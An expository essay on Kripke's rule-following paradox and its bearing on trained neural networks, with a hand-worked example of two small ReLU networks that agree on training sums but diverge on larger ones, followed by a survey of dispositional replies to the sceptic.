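# Rule-Following and the Function a Trained Neural Network Computes

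## Functions, rules and trained networks

The rule-following problem in the philosophy of language and mind is to explain what makes one way of applying a word or symbol to new cases correct and another incorrect, when a person has used it only a finite number of times. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised it in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) shaped most of the present debate. Kripke's example is addition. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit plus, but they fit equally well a function Kripke named quus, which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. The problem is then to say what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus.

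An artificial neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the outputs match a finite collection of examples. People then use the network on inputs outside that collection. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) compare the training data to the finite history of use in Kripke's argument. One large difference is that anyone who has a network's file can read every number in it, whereas nobody can look inside a speaker's head and find an exact description of what produces the answers. Judging whether this helps with Kripke's problem requires some vocabulary and an example small enough to check by hand.

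### Function, algorithm and rule

A function in extension, the standard notion in set theory, pairs every input in some domain with exactly one output. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) explains, two such functions are identical precisely when they assign the same values to the same arguments. Addition is then an infinite list in which 2 and 3 go with 5, 68 and 57 go with 125, and so on for every pair of whole numbers. The list contains no instructions for working out an entry. Changing one entry, so that 68 and 57 go with 124, gives a different function, but one that is just as well defined. *Kripkenstein*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, makes the same point about quus and addition.

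An algorithm is a procedure for working out a function's outputs. To add 68 and 57 by the column method taught at school, one adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and the carried 1 and writes 12 in front of the 5. Another algorithm is to count on 57 steps from 68. Both give 125, and both compute addition. In the encyclopedia's simpler example, "add one" and "add two, then subtract one" give the same value for every number through different steps.

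Mathematicians do not always distinguish functions from rules. Alonzo Church, who devised the λ-calculus (a formal notation for functions), defined a function as "a rule of correspondence" in a passage reproduced in *Introduction to the λ-calculus* (2024). The Notre Dame notes also introduce functions as rules. This usage is respectable, but it causes trouble when the dispute is about which rule someone is following. Here, "function" will therefore mean only the pairing of inputs with outputs.

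Many algorithms can compute the same function, so correct outputs are weak evidence of which one produced them. Barman and colleagues gave language models an explicit digit-by-digit procedure for addition and asked them to write out every intermediate state before the sum. On five-digit numbers, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct sequence of states. The written steps don't reveal how the model reached the other 66 correct sums, but it did not do so by carrying out the procedure as written.

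A rule that someone follows involves more than a function, because the person can break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone who has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and is following the rule "add 2". In that example, the continuation 12, 14, 16 is correct because it accords with the rule, and 13, 19, 20 is incorrect because it does not. But the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13, 19, 20 is also a function from positions to numbers, so the 13 is wrong only because the person was following "add 2".

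*Rule-Following I* (Reiland 2024) describes rule-following as a cluster of phenomena in which we seem to be both guided and "normatively" constrained by something general. To be guided, a person must do more than produce the right answers. *The Rule-Following Problem Problem and Its Solution* points out that one can act in accordance with a rule in each case without being aware of the rule. A falling stone, for example, conforms to the equation for free fall without any grasp of it. Because the constraint on a rule-follower is normative, a teacher corrects a pupil who is supposed to add 2 but writes 13 after 10, whereas physicists would correct the equation if stones began to depart from it.

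### How training sets the weights

A network turns inputs into outputs by simple arithmetic. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, writes the plainest case, a shallow network, as

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where x is a list of input numbers. Each term of the sum is one unit. The unit multiplies every input by a number of its own (the wⱼ), adds a constant bⱼ called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function σ. The network then multiplies each unit's result by aⱼ and adds everything up. All the adjustable numbers, biases included, will go by the name of weights. According to Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, the most widespread choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(u, 0): it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A deep network stacks layers of such units,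 so that the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. AlexNet, which won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, had 62 million weights, and networks with many billions are now common.

Training begins with a collection of examples, each pairing an input with the output the developers want for it, called the label. The weights usually start at random values. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels; a common one squares the difference between label and output and averages the squares over the examples. In a gradient step, the training program calculates the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then subtracts a small multiple of that derivative from the weight. The program repeats this step many times, usually on a small batch of examples at a time.

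A single training step can be worked out by hand for a network whose output for the numbers x and y is a · max(0, x + y), where a is the only adjustable weight and starts at 0.9. For the training example 20 + 30, with label 50, the output is 45 and the squared error is 25. The derivative of that error with respect to a is 2 × (45 − 50) × 50 = −500. If the program multiplies the derivative by 0.0001 and subtracts the result from the weight, a rises by 0.05 to 0.95. The output is then 47.5 and the squared error is 6.25. More steps bring a closer to 1. The calculation uses the input, the label and the current weight, but no description of addition.

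*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024) describes training in general terms. A learning algorithm receives sample pairs, usually drawn from an underlying goal function, and returns the weights of a network whose own function should approximate the goal function. Training uses only finitely many values of the goal function.

A network can fit its training data but do badly on other inputs, a failure known as overfitting. Developers therefore hold some examples back, train on the rest, and measure the network's accuracy on the held-out examples. An unseen input is any input that was not in the training data. If the examples are all sums of numbers below 57, unseen inputs include held-out sums, such as 31 + 44, but also sums with larger numbers, such as 68 + 57 or the sum of two twenty-digit numbers.

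A held-out test set usually comes from the same dataset as the training data, so it can miss a fault. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, recounts a case that Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019. An image classifier labelled pictures of horses correctly by relying on a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in the training set. The test pictures came from the same dataset, so the test did not expose the problem. Even without such a flaw in the data, a network can fail on inputs that are far from its training examples. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) notes that one can expect a network trained on lists of up to 20 items to fail at 20,000 items, or well before.

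### Two networks that agree below 57

The following family of small networks takes two whole numbers, zero or larger, and has one weight, c, that can vary:

N_c(x, y) = x + y − c · max(0, x + y − 112)

It is a case of Ye's formula with two ReLU units. One unit has input weights 1 and 1 and bias 0, and contributes x + y. The other has the same input weights but a bias of −112, so it outputs 0 until x + y exceeds 112. The network multiplies this second unit's output by −c.

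The adding network has c = 0, so the extra unit has no effect and the output is x + y for every pair. The saturating network has c = 1, so it subtracts any part of the sum above 112. Its output is x + y when the sum is at most 112, and 112 when the sum is larger.

The largest sum of two whole numbers below 57 is 56 + 56 = 112. For every such pair, max(0, x + y − 112) is 0, so the value of c does not affect the output and the two networks give the same answer. These pairs therefore produce no gradient for c. There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 of them, counting zero. If a developer trained on 2,600 and held out the other 649, both networks would have a loss of exactly 0 on both sets. For 68 + 57, the sum is 125, which is 13 more than 112. The adding network gives 125 − 0 × 13 = 125, and the saturating network gives 125 − 1 × 13 = 112.

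| Input | Adding network (c = 0) | Saturating network (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 + 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 100 + 5 | 105 | 105 |
| 57 + 56 | 113 | 112 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 112 |
| 500 + 500 | 1,000 | 112 |

In the row for 100 + 5, the networks agree even though 100 is far outside the training range, because whether they agree depends on the size of the sum. They agree on 6,441 pairs and disagree on all others. A tester who tries a few inputs from outside the training range might easily pick only ones on which the networks agree.

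The saturating network levels off at 112, whereas a quus network would drop to 5. It is used as the example because it is simpler, with a single unit being enough to make it depart from addition. Balestriero and colleagues describe how a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies one linear formula, plus a constant, within each, with no jumps at the borders. The saturating network has just two regions, which meet along the line x + y = 112, and every training pair lies on that line or on one side of it.

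### Three questions about 68 + 57

Suppose someone has one of these two networks, does not know which, and has seen it get all 3,249 small sums right. They could ask three different questions about what happens at 68 + 57, and these questions are easy to confuse.

Two networks can have the same record of observed behaviour and still give different outputs on unseen inputs. Budding gives a similar example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour fits the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, but it fits a rule about slitted and round pupils equally well. Testing the network on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would tell these two rules apart, but other pairs of rules would still fit the longer record. Barman and colleagues conclude that developers should not treat held-out accuracy as sufficient evidence that a model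 has acquired a rule. They recommend testing on systematically larger cases, because adding digits changes the size of the input but not the rule of addition. Someone who thinks that behaviour does support a prediction about an unseen sum such as 68 + 57 will probably want to add something to the record, such as a preference for simple continuations or a fact about what networks of this type tend to learn. Whether any such addition is legitimate is disputed.

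If the person now opens the file and reads the value of c, this could settle much that the record left open. In a network of two units, only one subtraction remains to be done, but larger networks are harder to interpret. Budding observes that the weights of a neural network, rather than separately stored rules, determine how it processes an input, but that individual weights do not generally correspond one-to-one to rules. The claim that the weights fix what a network computes is also ambiguous. It could mean that they settle the output for 68 + 57, the output for every pair of numbers however large, or the algorithm the network uses. The formula for N_c covers all whole numbers, but any computer that runs it has limited memory.

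People can agree that c is 1 and that the network outputs 112 for 68 + 57, and still disagree about whether 112 is a mistake. Someone who wanted sums will call it an error, but 112 is the correct value of another function, which returns the sum of x and y or 112, whichever is smaller. Programmers use capped addition on purpose, for instance in image software, where brightening a pixel has to stop at 255 because a byte can't hold a larger number. The training data alone don't settle the matter, since they included no label for 68 + 57 and every label they did include is correct for both functions. The weight c = 1 explains why the output is 112, but not what it should have been. So it is unclear so far whether the network is like the pupil, whose 13 the teacher corrects, or like the stone, in which case we would correct our description of the network as an adder.

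One can consistently hold that the weights determine every output and that nothing about the network makes any output wrong. The following sections take up the three questions in order, beginning with Kripke's argument about a human speaker.

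## Kripke's argument about new cases

Kripke described the argument of *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke", a phrase quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*. He did not present it as his own or quite attribute it to Wittgenstein, and philosophers often call its hybrid author Kripkenstein. The argument is against the ordinary belief that what a speaker meant by a word in the past settles how they have to use it now to keep meaning the same thing.

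### The speaker, the sceptic and quus

Everyone has added only finitely many pairs of numbers, so for each of us there is some sum in which both numbers are larger than any we have added before. Kripke supposes that 68 + 57 is such a sum for a speaker, who works it out and answers 125. In *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, Guardo (2023) emphasises that Kripke calls this answer correct in two senses. It is arithmetically correct because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and "metalinguistically" correct if the function that the speaker has always intended by "+" gives 125 for those two numbers.

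Kripke's sceptic accepts the arithmetic and questions only the metalinguistic claim. He suggests that the speaker has perhaps always used "+" for quus, written ⊕, which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. For example, 20 ⊕ 30 is 50 and 56 ⊕ 56 is 112, but 68 ⊕ 57 is 5. Every answer the speaker has given fits quus as well as plus. If the sceptic's hypothesis is true, a speaker who wants to use "+" as before should now answer 5 for 68 + 57, and 125 is a mistake. Kripke grants that the hypothesis is wild and that anyone who put it forward sincerely would be crazy. But it involves no contradiction, so if it is false, some fact about the speaker must make it false.

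The lecture notes *Kripkenstein* describe a bookshop customer who picks up two textbooks, one for $68 and one for $57, and says "57 + 68 = 5, so I owe $5". Surely the customer has said something false. Yet if they meant quus by "+", the equation was true. Whether a sentence is true depends partly on what the speaker means by it, so if no fact settles which function "+" stood for, it is hard to see how past sums could have been true or false.

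The sceptic allows that the speaker remembers everything, reasons faultlessly, and has access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour that could bear on what they meant. Inner episodes count as much as observable behaviour. If the speaker still can't identify the fact that made it the case that they meant plus, forgetting can't be the reason. The sceptic at first questions only what the speaker meant in the past, because two people can hardly argue without assuming that their words mean something. The argument then extends to the present. If nothing made it the case that the speaker meant plus yesterday, nothing makes it the case today, since the facts about today are of the same kinds.

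### Two conditions on an answer

Kripke sets two conditions for an answer on page 11 of the book. It must say what fact about the speaker constitutes their meaning plus and not quus, and that fact must, "in some sense, show how I am justified in giving the answer '125'". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the extensionality condition and the normativity condition.

To meet the extensionality condition, a fact must determine the right answer in each of infinitely many cases, such as 4 for 2 + 2, 110 for 55 + 55, and 125 for 68 + 57. The condition also applies to ordinary words. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, observes that if someone means horse by "horse", the word applies correctly to horses in Imperial Armenia and on Alpha Centauri, and not to the cows there. Kripke's example is "tabair", a word for any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel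 Tower and any chair that is. A speaker who has never come across furniture at the base of the tower has used "table" in a way that fits both meanings. Few philosophers reject the condition, since a word that applied no more correctly to one thing than to another would have no meaning.

The normativity condition is harder to pin down. Kripke says that the "directions" for what the speaker should do in each instance must somehow be "contained" in the fact of meaning. Without them, the sceptic could fairly call the answer 125 arbitrary. "Contained" cannot mean that the speaker has already thought about 68 + 57, since by hypothesis they have not. Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, believes that Kripke wrongly traced the whole paradox to a clash between finite minds and an infinity of cases. On Lawson's view, a speaker needs only a process that can deal with any case as it comes up,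 not an infinite list in the head. The column method of addition takes a few lines to write down and covers every pair of whole numbers. This seems right as far as it goes, but those lines cover every pair only if they already have a definite meaning, and the sceptic will ask what gave them that meaning.

Kripke's readers also disagree about what it would take for the fact to justify the answer. Many take him to hold that a fact about what a speaker means is a fact about what the speaker ought to say. He writes that the relation of meaning to future action is "normative, not descriptive", which suggests that someone who means plus by "+" ought to answer 125, whatever they will in fact answer. Boghossian's 1989 version is more modest. He calls the normativity of meaning a new name for the familiar fact that meaningful words have conditions of correct use, and he infers that we should be able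 to read off the correct use of a word from whatever gives it its meaning. Whether this adds anything to the extensionality condition depends on whether calling a use correct already implies that the speaker ought to make it, which philosophers still dispute.

Colin McGinn proposed that normativity consists in meaning now what one meant earlier. Boghossian objects that this would make the condition far too easy to satisfy. Kripke plainly had in mind a test that some theories fail. But any theory that assigned a meaning to a speaker's words at each moment, however crazy the assignment, would pass this one, because it would let us check whether the meanings at two moments matched.

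Other readers stress guidance. Kripke remarks that someone who adds does not call out numbers at random or make "an unjustified leap in the dark". Reiland (2024) argues in *Rule-Following II* that an answer to the sceptic must therefore make sense of how a word's meaning guides the speaker in using it and makes that use rational from the speaker's own point of view. He restricts this requirement to language. People use words intentionally, but a mind can't always be acting intentionally when it represents something as a table, because acting intentionally already requires representation. A theory of how mental states get their content may therefore not need to explain guidance. Hannah Ginsborg, who has written a series of papers on Kripke's argument, rejects the requirement even for speakers if it means that they must consult something that comes between the question and the answer.

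A stricter demand is that the speaker be able to cite the fact as a reason. Lawson finds this demand in Kripke's remark about the Peano axioms, a short list of laws from which the sums of whole numbers follow. Most people who use the plus sign have never heard of these laws, so even if the laws determine what "+" means, they can hardly be what justifies those people in answering as they do. In José Zalabardo's version, as reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speakers must consciously engage with the facts that determine how they should answer.

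The choice between these readings matters. Suppose a surgeon discovered a circuit in the speaker's brain whose structure singled out addition and so satisfied the extensionality condition. The speaker did not know about the circuit and could not have cited it as a reason. It is also unclear that a circuit which causes someone to say 125 makes 125 the answer they ought to give. A philosopher who asks only for correct extensions might be satisfied with the circuit, but one who asks for guidance or reasons would not be.

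### Instructions and their interpretation

The natural reply to the sceptic is that nobody learns addition by extrapolating from a list of examples. The speaker learned a general method, which Kripke describes as "engraved on my mind as on a slate". In his example, the speaker adds x and y by counting out x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushing the heaps together and counting the result. For 68 and 57 this gives 125, which seems to rule out the possibility that the speaker meant quus.

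The sceptic then asks what the speaker meant by "count", and suggests that they may have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless someone formed it by joining two heaps of which at least one had 57 marbles or more, in which case the answer is 5. If heaps of 20 and 30 are joined, the result counts and quounts to 50, but if heaps of 68 and 57 are joined, the result quounts to 5. The speaker has never joined a heap of 57 or more to another, so everything they have done with the word "count" fits quounting as well. The instruction on the slate also has the same wording on either interpretation.

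Adding a further instruction, such as "match each marble with the next numeral until none are left", does not help the speaker, because "next" and "each" can be reinterpreted in the same way. *Kripkenstein* extends the point to the algorithms that children learn at school. Each of them uses symbols that themselves need a meaning, and many people who mean addition by "+" could not state an algorithm for it. So the speaker faces a regress in which every rule needs another rule to interpret it. If the speaker declares that some instruction admits only one interpretation, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the sceptic will ask why it cannot be reinterpreted when the others could. A speaker who has no answer must either admit that nothing fixes the interpretation or credit the instruction with a power that nobody can explain.

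Wittgenstein stated the resulting paradox in section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. A rule could not determine any course of action, because every course of action can accord with the rule on some interpretation. Every course of action can then also conflict with the rule, so there is neither accord nor conflict.

Someone may object that the speaker had a thought in mind, and that thoughts, unlike sentences, do not need interpreting. Boghossian concludes that the sceptic need not assume that people think in an inner language, only that some state or event in the speaker carries the content, whether or not it has anything like grammar. We can then ask what makes that state a thought about counting rather than quounting. One could reply that nothing further does, and so treat meaning as primitive.

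In a footnote, Kripke extends the argument to a speaker who has explicitly thought of every entry in the addition table and stored a separate direction for each, including one to reply "125" when asked for 68 + 57. The sceptic can give these directions a non-standard interpretation too. Guardo takes this to show that the puzzle was never essentially about new cases, and Kripke compares the observation that we have considered only finitely many cases to a ladder that can be kicked away. Lawson thinks that a clash between the finite and the infinite remains even here, since the sceptic can keep demanding a justification for each justification. Guardo's reading seems more natural, because even a speaker with the whole table in mind has nothing to settle what would count as complying with the directions.

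### Images, feelings and Fregean senses

Mental images, like instructions, do not settle which rule the speaker is following. Suppose that whenever the speaker sees a plus sign, they picture two heaps of marbles sliding together. The picture fits both counting and quounting, and it does not show how to treat heaps larger than the ones in it.

Kripke also rejects the proposal that meaning plus is a special feeling, which the speaker recognises by introspection. He doubts that introspection reveals such a feeling, and argues that it "would not tell me what to do in new cases" even if it did. If reading "+" came with a distinctive tingle, the tingle would not favour 125 over 5. Reiland accepts this as an objection to an account of what guides a speaker, but does not think it refutes the different theory that consciousness gives mental states their content. He would judge that theory on independent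 grounds.

The German logician Gottlob Frege held that a word expresses a sense, an abstract object outside any individual mind that determines what the word refers to. If the sense of "plus" determines addition by its nature, it needs no interpretation. But there is presumably also a sense that determines quus, and something about the speaker has to make it true that they grasped one rather than the other. If that something is an image or an instruction, the sceptic can reinterpret it as before.

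Kripke also considers and rejects the speaker's dispositions, the workings of a machine that adds, the simplicity of the plus hypothesis, and the suggestion that meaning plus is a primitive state, though each has had able defenders since. Guardo calls Kripke's overall argument inductive because it proceeds by elimination. Each failed candidate makes it more likely that none will succeed, but one successful candidate would overturn the argument.

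### Hume's problem and Goodman's

Kripke's problem differs from the old problem of induction, though both concern a step from finitely many past cases to a new one. David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies us in expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones, such as expecting the sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far. His question assumes that there will be a fact about tomorrow's sunrise, which we can find out by waiting. Waiting would not answer Kripke's sceptic, who may agree that the speaker will answer 125 tomorrow and on every later occasion. If the speaker meant quus, those answers will all be mistakes. Kripke insists that he instructs himself what he ought to do with the plus sign, rather than predicting what he will do with it.

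Nelson Goodman's puzzle, from the 1950s, is closer to Kripke's argument. Something is grue if it is green before a certain time t and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined before t is green, so the evidence fits both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are all grue. The two hypotheses lead to different predictions about emeralds after t, and Goodman asked why the evidence supports only one of them. He took for granted that "green" means green and "grue" means grue. Kripke asks whether a speaker who has said "green" all these years meant green or grue. Examining an emerald after t will refute one of Goodman's hypotheses, but it won't show whether calling the emerald "green" is faithful to what the speaker meant.

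Kripke himself uses a version of grue in which past objects were grue if they were green then, and present objects are grue if they are blue now. Guardo argues that this example is better than quus, which differs from plus only for numbers that the speaker has never added. He defines a function, grus, for which x grus y equalled x + y in the past but now always equals 5. A speaker may have answered "56 + 56" with "112" a hundred times. Those answers all fit grus, but if "+" means grus, the correct answer today is 5. Past answers therefore do not determine the correct answer now, even for sums the speaker has already done.

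Kripke called this the most radical and original sceptical problem in philosophy, but he also compared it with the work of Hume, Goodman and others. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* treats this combination as strange. It seems less strange given that Kripke and Goodman asked different questions. Kripke borrowed the bent predicates from Goodman, who used them to ask which hypothesis the evidence supports, but Kripke used them to ask whether a speaker's words have any meaning for a hypothesis to describe.

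### A problem about knowledge or about facts

Boghossian argues that the sceptic's problem is whether there is a fact about what the speaker meant, not whether the speaker can know it, even though the sceptic keeps asking how the speaker knows that they meant plus. Someone who is sceptical about knowledge argues that our limited faculties cannot give us justified opinions on some subject, whatever the truth about it may be. But Kripke allows the speaker omniscient access to their whole behavioural, mental and physical history. If the speaker still cannot justify any claim about what they meant, Boghossian reasons, we must conclude that there was no fact about it. Kripke similarly writes that not even an omniscient being could find a fact that distinguished plus from quus, and he calls the reference to such a being "merely a dramatic device".

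Miller's *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* defends this as the standard interpretation and restates the argument without mentioning knowledge. In this version, if I mean addition by "+", some fact about my mental life, behavioural dispositions or social history constitutes my meaning it. No such fact does, so I do not mean addition by "+".

Ginsborg thinks that knowledge plays an indispensable part. She compares the argument to Descartes's, in which I do not know that I am sitting by the fire because I can't rule out that I am dreaming. In Miller's reconstruction, her version runs roughly as follows:

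1. If I don't know that I meant addition and not quaddition, I don't know that I ought to answer "125" to accord with my earlier uses of "+".
2. No evidence I could obtain, even in principle, would justify my claim to have meant addition.
3. So I don't know that I meant addition.
4. So I don't know that I ought to answer "125".
5. But to mean something by an expression, I need to know how I ought to use it to accord with my earlier uses.
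6. So I don't mean anything by "+".

She reaches the same conclusion as Boghossian's sceptic, but only through step 4, which is a claim about knowledge. *Putting Wittgenstein Back into Kripkenstein* (2024) also reads the argument as one about knowledge, and defends this reading as closer to Wittgenstein.

Ginsborg also argues that the standard interpretation makes the sceptic too easy to answer, since one can reply that facts about meaning are primitive. Miller objects that anyone who gives this reply must still explain how speakers know what they mean without inference, even though their later behaviour can show them to be wrong. If someone claims to mean addition and then confidently answers 5 to every large sum, for example, we will stop saying that they mean addition. Ginsborg also asks why a failure to justify a belief should show that there is no corresponding fact. Miller answers that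 the sceptic needs to assume only that facts about meaning are discoverable, not that all facts are. He cites Crispin Wright's parallel with humour, that it would be very odd to hold that something might be funny in a way that nobody could ever detect.

The standard interpretation has better support as a reading of Kripke, because he writes that the challenge is "not really an epistemological one". Ginsborg takes this remark to describe only the conclusion, but Miller points out that the omniscient God appears among the premises in the same passage. Still, mentioning God adds nothing to the argument, because an omniscient being would know that the speaker meant plus if there were such a fact. Saying that God would find no such fact therefore already asserts that there is none. Kripke can support that assertion only by eliminating the candidates for such a fact.

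Kripke's sceptic grants speakers complete access to what is in their own heads, and still raises the problem. A complete printout of a network's weights would therefore not, by itself, solve the corresponding problem for the network.

### The sceptic's conclusion

The sceptic concludes that no fact makes it the case that the speaker meant either plus or quus, since the facts favour neither function over the other. Nothing in the reasoning is special to "+", so the conclusion extends to all language: "There can be no such thing as meaning anything by any word." As Guardo notes, the argument threatens the link between the sign "+" and the addition function, not the existence of the function.

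Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable", and elsewhere "incredible and self-defeating". It is self-defeating because, if no words mean anything, neither do the words in which the sceptic states it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits George Wilson with separating the claim that no facts about a speaker of the sort the sceptic was looking for constitute their meaning something from the claim that nobody means anything. The Wittgenstein of Kripke's book accepts the first claim but tries to avoid the second by appealing to a speaker's agreement with a community. Kripke never officially endorsed this appeal, and *Kripke against Kripkenstein* (Reinikainen 2024) argues from remarks in Kripke's book that he rejected it. Anyone else who finds the conclusion intolerable and rejects the appeal to a community has to show either that Kripke dismissed some candidate fact too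 quickly or that his conditions were too strict.

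## What a speaker would say: dispositional accounts

Philosophers who think Kripke dismissed a candidate too quickly most often mean the speaker's dispositions. A disposition is what a thing would do in given circumstances, whether or not they arise. A glass is fragile even if it sits untouched in a cupboard for fifty years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) makes the point that nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. Likewise, a speaker may have been disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 for years before anyone asked. Their past answers fit quus as well as plus, but all along they would have said 125 and not 5. If what they meant depends on what they would have said, they did not mean quus.

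Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, tells a similar story about an invented colour word, "karatakai". People have used it for the colour of a certain ripe fruit, and they now come across a shade they have never seen. Past use alone doesn't settle whether the new shade is karatakai. But speakers had countless dispositions towards the word, and each past use manifested only one of them. They already had dispositions about the new shade, though nothing had yet triggered them.

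The view may also explain how meaning fits into the physical world. In *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?* (2015), Boghossian remarks that philosophers who worry about how the mind relates to the body usually focus on consciousness and have tended to be optimistic about meaning. Dispositions are a large part of the reason. A glass would break if struck because of its microscopic structure, and a speaker would say 125 because of the state of their brain, so explaining either fact seems to require nothing beyond physics and biology.

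### The simple version

On the simplest dispositional theory, a speaker means addition by "+" if and only if, for any two whole numbers x and y, they would answer "x + y = ?" with their sum. Similarly, a speaker means cat by "cat" if they would apply the word to cats and to nothing else.

The theory is meant to be reductive, so it has to describe the dispositions without using words such as "means", "intends" or "correct". Saying that people mean addition when they are disposed to use "+" correctly would rely on the notion the theory is supposed to explain. Most of the arguments below depend on this restriction.

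Kripke's objections apply to more than this one theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian counts as dispositional any theory on which a word's meaning depends on its role in reasoning or on what causes people to use it, and these are two of the most popular approaches to meaning. Reiland notes that recent defenders of dispositional accounts mostly apply them to the content of mental states, not to the meaning of words. He thinks this is because Kripke argued convincingly that a disposition settles what speakers will do with a word but cannot guide them. That objection concerns what speakers should say. Two others apply even if we ask only for the right extension.

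### Numbers too large to add

Reading out a number with a billion billion digits, at one digit a second, would take over thirty billion years. A speaker asked about two such numbers would die long before hearing the whole question, so there is no answer they would give. Boghossian calls such numbers inaccessible, and all but finitely many numbers are inaccessible to any given speaker.

Kripke uses them to define a new version of quus:

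x ⊕′ y = x + y, if x and y are small enough for the speaker to have any disposition to add them
x ⊕′ y = 5, otherwise

Everything the speaker has said or would say fits this function. Testing them on more sums can't help, because plus and the new quus agree on every sum the speaker could finish. If the speaker could handle longer numbers than we had thought, the sceptic would only have to move the boundary. This is the finitude problem. A language model has a similar limit in its context window, which is the most text it can process at once.

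Guardo prefers to call this the cardinality argument, because the number of dispositions is not really the issue. A speaker might have infinitely many dispositions about 2 + 2 alone, one for each place where someone could ask the question, and still have none about inaccessible numbers. The problem also arises outside arithmetic. In a passage that Lawson cites, Boghossian points out that even if the world contains only finitely many dogs, "dog" applies to every possible dog and to nothing else. Nobody has a disposition to respond to each possible dog.

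### Dispositions to make mistakes

The error problem concerns sums that the speaker can handle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a speaker, Smith, systematically answers 28 to 19 + 19. She adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8, forgets to carry the 1, and adds 1 and 1 to get 2. By the same method she would answer 52 to 28 + 34. But she gets 20 + 30 and 31 + 44 right, because no column in those sums reaches 10.

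We would ordinarily say that Smith means addition but makes mistakes when a sum requires carrying. The simple theory implies that she means a different function, whose value at 19 and 19 is 28, and that she computes it perfectly. Kripke mentions people who forget to carry, and says that "+" means addition for them as it does for us.

The theory implies that Smith meant something else by "+". That would not be absurd if she had never carried in her life and rejected every correction, but the theory implies the same about any mistake that a speaker is disposed to make. Suppose that someone who is very tired would forget to carry in 68 + 57 and answer 115. Then the theory either makes 115 a correct answer or, if they would say 125 after a night's sleep, doesn't settle which answer is correct. The theory has the same problem with words for things in the world. *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist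 accounts of semantic content* (Berg, 2025) adapts an example of Boghossian's in which someone sees cows on a dark and foggy night and calls them horses. Because they would do this on any such night, the simple theory implies that "horse" applies correctly to cows in fog as well as to horses.

If whatever a speaker would say were correct, they could never be wrong, and calling them right would be empty. Kripke quotes Wittgenstein's remark that if whatever seems right to me is right, "here we can't talk about right". Lawson therefore requires any answer to the sceptic to allow for error, among other conditions.

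### A glass on Alpha Centauri

In 1984, Simon Blackburn replied that the finitude problem would count equally against ordinary dispositions. A fragile glass could break at infinitely many places and times, and on infinitely many surfaces. Nobody could get it to Alpha Centauri before it decayed, yet we readily accept that it would break if someone struck it there. Blackburn suggests that a speaker's dispositions extend beyond their lifetime in the same way. The answer they would accept for a sum too large for them to work out is the one they would reach by repeating, often enough, procedures they are already disposed to use.

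The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Blackburn cannot appeal to procedures, because using a procedure is following a rule, and the theory has yet to establish whether the speaker is following the rule for addition. Blackburn can say only that the speaker would give the sum if the speaker's dispositions with small numbers could also operate with inaccessible ones.

Boghossian argues that even this weaker claim is false, because the speaker is unlike the glass. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri with its present physical structure, which explains why it would break. To answer a question about inaccessible numbers, a speaker would need a brain the size of the universe, say. With such a brain they would no doubt give the sum. They would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody infers from this that they now have the potential to win the world championship.

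Guardo makes a similar point about a diamond cup. The cup would break if someone gave it the microscopic structure of ordinary glass and then struck it, but this does not make it fragile, because it does not actually have that structure. Dispositionalists hold that a word has its meaning because of what actually goes on in speakers' heads, so they cannot appeal to what would go on in very different heads. This seems a good reply to Blackburn, but it leaves open whether a smaller change that kept the speaker's brain as it is would be enough.

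### Ideal conditions

A dispositionalist could also hold that a speaker means addition if they would give the sum under ideal conditions. One obvious condition is that the speaker makes no mistakes. But a mistake is an answer that does not fit what the speaker means, so the theory would then be using meaning to explain meaning.

Kripke thought that giving the speaker a longer life and a larger brain also involves this circle, though this is not obvious. Surgeons could enlarge a brain in many ways, and some of the resulting people would add while others did something else. If we consider only enlargements that leave the speaker able to carry out their intentions, then someone who meant addition will give sums, and someone who meant quus will give values of quus. Kripke grants that the statement about what the speaker would do "is true enough", but argues that it is true only because of what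 they meant.

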